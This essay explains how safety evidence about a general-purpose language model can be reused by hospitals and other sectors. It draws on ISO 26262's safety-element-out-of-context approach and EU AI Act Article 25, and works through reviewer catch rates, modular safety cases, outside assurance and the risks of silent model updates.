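| The deployed system | Tired staff notice errors in an intelligence summary | Exercises with real reports and time pressure | When the model, the staff or the enemy's methods change |

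## How evidence about a model can be reused in a sector's system

Few companies that build on a general-purpose model could afford to repeat all of its developer's tests. They need a way to use the developer's evidence without applying it to things the developer never tested. Carmakers already do this with computer chips. A chip maker sells one design to many companies, and often doesn't know whether a particular chip will control a steering lock or a window.

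### The safety element out of context

ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, explains how the method works for software.

The supplier doesn't know the final vehicle, so it assumes a set of safety requirements, gives each one an ASIL, and develops and tests the part to that level. It also writes down *assumptions of use*, the conditions the buyer has to meet. Both lists go into a safety manual. The supplier's evidence then supports the claim that the part meets the assumed requirements if the assumptions of use hold.

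The company that builds the part into a vehicle, known as the integrator, has to do the rest:

1. Work out the safety requirements from the vehicle itself, and check that the supplier's assumed requirements match them.
2. Confirm that the assumptions of use hold in this vehicle.
3. Follow the safety manual, and justify any departure from it.
4. Find another way to meet any safety requirement that the part doesn't cover.

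If the assumptions made about a part don't match the vehicle, either the part is unsuitable or the vehicle needs extra safety measures. Chip makers use similar terms. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions.

Suppose a supplier develops software that locks the steering column only when the car is standing still, and the supplier assumes that the car's network detects damaged speed messages. The supplier's tests apply to a car whose network does this. If a second carmaker's network doesn't, a damaged message could read as zero and lock the steering at 100 km/h. The second carmaker can't rely on the supplier's safety case, even though every statement in it is still true.

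In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues attach evidence to individual *safety contracts*, each of which pairs an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee about the part. Strong contracts must hold wherever the part is used, while weak contracts add guarantees for particular settings. They tried this on software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position in two different construction machines. The method also reveals gaps. If one part's timing guarantee depends on how the software was compiled, and a related part's guarantee doesn't mention this, someone has to re-examine the second guarantee.

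### A safety manual for a language model

A language model could come with a similar manual. Here is an invented one for a model that summarises patient records:

| Topic | Assumption or statement |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Typed clinical notes of up to 50 pages, with no handwriting |
| Languages | English and German; the supplier has tested no others |
| Tools | The model can read records but can't change them or search the web |
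| Version | One dated version with fixed instructions and settings, and 90 days' notice of any change |
| Known failures | It sometimes omits allergies, or records a cancelled treatment as given |
| Monitoring | The buyer checks 200 summaries a month and reports serious errors |

The table would be useful, but its assumptions are harder to define precisely than a chip's. A chip maker can state a range of temperatures and voltages, and the integrator can measure both. Nobody can list all the variations in "typed clinical notes", which might include a pasted email, a local abbreviation or a sentence in Polish. A chip that works at 20°C and 80°C will probably work at 50°C, but a model that summarises two notes correctly may fail on a similar third note.

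Unused abilities are another problem. ISO 26262 lets an integrator keep functions it doesn't need if it ensures they stay switched off. Nobody can reliably switch off a language model's ability to give medical advice while keeping its ability to summarise medical records. The integrator can limit what the model reads, which tools it has and where its output goes, and has to rely heavily on those limits instead.

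Even the error rate is harder to state. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from conversations, and found a verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. (The lead author works at Composo, an AI evaluation company.) The result depended heavily on how strictly the AI reviewers judged possible errors. The reviewers confirmed 9.3% of a sample of candidate errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. A supplier's manual therefore has to include the rule for counting errors as well as the rate.

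### Who owes what under Article 25

Article 25(1) of the AI Act covers a similar handover. A company or public body becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that turned a general office assistant into a triage tool for its emergency department would become the provider, because emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

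The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new one. The amended Article 25(2), in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes three specific duties:

- to hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance;
- to tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails;
- to give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

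This is close to what an integrator gets in a safety manual, plus access for tests. But none of it applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The hospital would still have all the duties of a provider, but no right to the evidence it needs to fulfil them, so it should read the supplier's terms before it builds anything. The exception is fair to a small company that never meant its writing assistant for hospitals, but less fair when a large developer uses a standard sentence in its terms to avoid the work while still selling to hospitals.

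Article 25(4) sets a separate duty for companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, including AI models. The provider and the supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The duty has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. It does exempt tools and components published under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models.

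So a developer that puts its model's weights online could have to sign a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system with them, even though it may not know who those companies are. It is hard to see how this would work in practice. A small company that buys access from a large developer may have little power to negotiate its agreement.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25. Until that article applies, a buyer gets only what it can negotiate or what other rules require.

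### One error rate and two reviewers

Suppose a model summarises patient records, and 2% of its summaries contain a serious error, such as a missing allergy. A clinician reads every summary before anyone acts on it. The share of summaries that still contain a serious error afterwards is:

remaining errors = error rate × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
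| Serious errors in the model's summaries | 2% | 2% |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 30% |
| Serious errors that remain | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Errors per day, with 500 summaries | 2 | 7 |

The model's error rate would have to fall to about 0.57% for the hurried reviewer to do as well as the careful one. A hospital that let its careful reviewers become hurried would lose as much safety as one that kept them careful but bought a model with 3.5 times the error rate.

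Both catch rates are plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images, far more often than in this example, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work.

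Reviewers did better in other studies. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of a model's responses, and the doctors overseeing the model identified most of it. The share of errors that reviewers catch varies a great deal with the task and the people, and a supplier can't know it for a hospital it has never visited.

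Models with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A supplier can state, for example, that a particular version of a model made serious errors in 2% of summaries, on a described set of records and under a published counting rule. The unit matters as much as the rule. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 clinical sentences in which 1.47% contained invented content. If errors fell independently, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one, so a buyer who mistook the per-sentence rate for a per-summary rate would greatly underestimate how many summaries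 contain errors.

Only the hospital can measure how the model does on the hospital's own records and how many of the model's errors staff catch. To measure the catch rate, the hospital could plant 100 serious errors in test summaries, which is faster than waiting for 100 natural errors. At an error rate of 2%, those would take about 5,000 summaries to appear. If staff caught 80 of the planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 72% and 88%, which would leave an error in 0.24% to 0.56% of summaries after review. Staff should review the test summaries at their normal speed and without knowing which ones contain errors, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

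The planted errors should include missing facts, because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to notice. Automated reviewers seem especially bad at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight standard reviewer designs, and none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Two methods that first list the facts in the conversation did better. One of them flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. If 2% of notes had an omission, only about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

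**What an update invalidates.** Suppose the supplier releases a version that makes serious errors in only 1.5% of summaries. The old version mostly invented facts, which reviewers noticed, but the new one mostly omits them. If reviewers now catch only 30% of the errors, 1.05% of summaries still contain errors after review, more than twice as many as before. The system is then worse even though the model has improved. An update can therefore make the hospital's own measurements outdated, as well as the supplier's.

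| Evidence | Who can produce it | After an update to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a described set of records | Supplier | Test again |
| List of known failures | Supplier, with reports from users | Check the old ones and look for new ones |
| Error rate on the hospital's records | Hospital | Test again |
| Share of errors that staff catch | Hospital | Test again, unless the kinds of error are the same |
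| How much harm a missed allergy can do | Hospital | Still valid |
| Time that staff have for each summary | Hospital | Still valid, if the summaries are no longer or harder to read |

### What the four buyers could share

The hospital, carmaker, bank and defence ministry could all use the same records of the model's version and training data, the same security audit of its weights, and the same tests for dangerous capabilities. They could also share a list of known failures and the software that runs the tests.

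Fewer organisations can reuse tests of a particular skill. The hospital and the ministry both need to know whether summaries drop qualifications such as "possibly", so a test on public documents could serve both. The carmaker would learn little from it about voice commands in a noisy car. None of the four could use another's figures for how often staff catch errors or how much harm an error does.

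Evidence can also flow back to the supplier. If the bank reports that the model sometimes changes account numbers, the supplier can warn the hospital to check patient numbers. The ministry may have to keep its findings secret, so it would probably receive more evidence than it shared.

### Safety cases made of modules

A modular safety case keeps the supplier's argument separate from the buyer's. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a network of reusable modules in which only the specific claims and evidence change between systems. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) links the modules of an assurance case through contracts.

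For the record summaries, the supplier would argue in its module that serious errors occur in at most 2% of summaries of typed English notes. The hospital would argue in one module that its records fit that description and in another that reviewers catch at least 80% of errors. Together, the three modules would support the claim that at most 0.4% of summaries reach a doctor with a serious error. If the supplier replaced the model, the hospital could see which claims needed new evidence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces changes in this way for AI agents. For example, if a payment company changes its access policy, engineers can follow the links from that policy to every contract that depends on it.

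The boundary between modules still has to be in the right place. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the case of RobotCorp, which builds on Google's Gemini 2.5 agent. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured by RobotCorp, and treats the agent that Google supplied as part of the surroundings. This division is sensible because RobotCorp can't inspect Google's training process. But the argument relies on the supplied agent, so somebody still needs evidence about it.

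*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) objects that tests of models and of finished applications both miss the interactions between components. Suppose the summary model omits an allergy, and separate prescribing software treats a blank allergy field as "no allergies". Each part may have passed its own tests. A modular case catches this only if the prescribing software's module includes the assumption that the allergy list is complete, and someone compares that assumption with the summary model's known failures. Testing the two parts together would find the problem more reliably.

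### Outside assurance of a deployment

A buyer that lacks the skills to do all this could hire someone else. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) made a detailed proposal in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC develops a private standard for AI agents and issues certificates under it so, as it discloses, it would gain if regulators encouraged outside assurance.

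AIUC's *Response to Consultation* asks for a documented conclusion about each important or high-risk deployment. The document would describe the system and what it may do, the tests and their limits, the remaining risks, the person responsible for the decision, and the changes that require a new assessment. These would include a new model version, different instructions, an extra tool, wider permissions and a new group of customers. The buyer would normally repeat only the tests that a change affects, if it could show that the rest of the system was unaffected.

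In one of AIUC's examples, an AI agent might issue an unauthorized refund. The financial institution limits which tools the agent can use and how much it can refund, a tester tries to get past those limits, and the institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC also wants suppliers to give consistent information and notice of changes, and says that these disclosures and a review of the deployment cannot replace each other.

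Most of this is good advice, and it matches what bank validators already do with suppliers' models. The case for paying an outsider to do the review is weaker. AIUC accepts that a bank's own independent staff could do it, and warns that reliance on a few assessors could spread the same false confidence across many firms. It gives no evidence that deployments with outside assurance cause fewer losses. As in any audit, an assessor may also be reluctant to fail the buyer who pays it.

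In Singapore's 2025 pilot, 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants mostly relied on test data specific to each use and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test for harmful content. This supports the view that a supplier's general scores provide limited evidence about a particular deployment.

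Changi General Hospital and the consulting firm SoftServe tested a system that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when the patient should return. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how they compared eight extracted facts, and then the recommendation, with answers from clinical experts. The recommendation was sometimes right even though one of the facts was wrong, so testing only the recommendation would have missed those errors.

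The test used about 100 reports and took about 30 hours of staff time, which many hospitals could manage, though it needed busy clinicians throughout. A system with a 2% error rate would make no errors in 100 reports about 13% of the time, so a test of this size couldn't confirm such a rate. Because the results are confidential, another hospital can copy the method but can't reuse the evidence.

Singapore has continued the programme as a permanent "sandbox", which had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That month the government announced a scheme to accredit AI testers, which should help buyers choose a competent one. The published accounts of the tests describe the methods used but don't compare later failures in tested and untested systems.

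### Secrets, blame, silent updates and unchecked assumptions

Suppliers may refuse to share evidence because it contains trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold failure rates, since a competitor can't rebuild a model from knowing that it omits allergies. A trusted outside reviewer could help with evidence that is withheld, as with suppliers' models in banking. Suppliers can also take part in tests, as Google did when it joined three Singaporean agencies for a four-month trial of AI agents, launched in August 2025 and described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*.

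Liability gives suppliers a reason to say as little as possible. A supplier that promises a 2% error rate might have to pay if the rate is actually 3%. It could protect itself by writing assumptions so strict that no hospital could meet them, for example that an expert must check every word. A buyer should treat such a condition as a sign that the supplier isn't offering usable evidence. Developers might also leave all testing to their customers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications that shares its title with the benchmark review by Bean and colleagues, acknowledges this risk and says that application tests should complement developers' own evaluations, not replace them.

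**Silent updates** are already a practical problem. None of the three scribe products that Fox and colleagues tested gave a version identifier, so the team could only record the dates of the notes. A hospital whose contract neither fixes the version nor requires notice of changes could regularly check a fresh sample of 500 summaries. At a 2% rate of serious errors, it would expect to find 10. If it raised an alarm at 16 or more, it would get a false alarm about one time in twenty and detect a doubling of the error rate about 85% of the time. But checking 500 summaries properly takes days of clinical work, which the hospital could avoid if the supplier sent a one-line notice of each update.

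The hardest objection to answer is that people may not check the assumptions behind reused evidence. ZVEI warns that buyers of ready-made safety parts can easily overlook the work they still have to do. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 without testing it on the new rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, which produced a number too large for the software to handle.

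Software can check some assumptions each time the system is used. It can reject a record that is too long or in an untested language, and refuse to run if the model's version has changed. Other assumptions need a named person to check them on set dates. If the safety case depends on reviewers having two minutes for each summary, that person has to check the logs each month and be able to reduce the number of summaries if the time falls to forty seconds.
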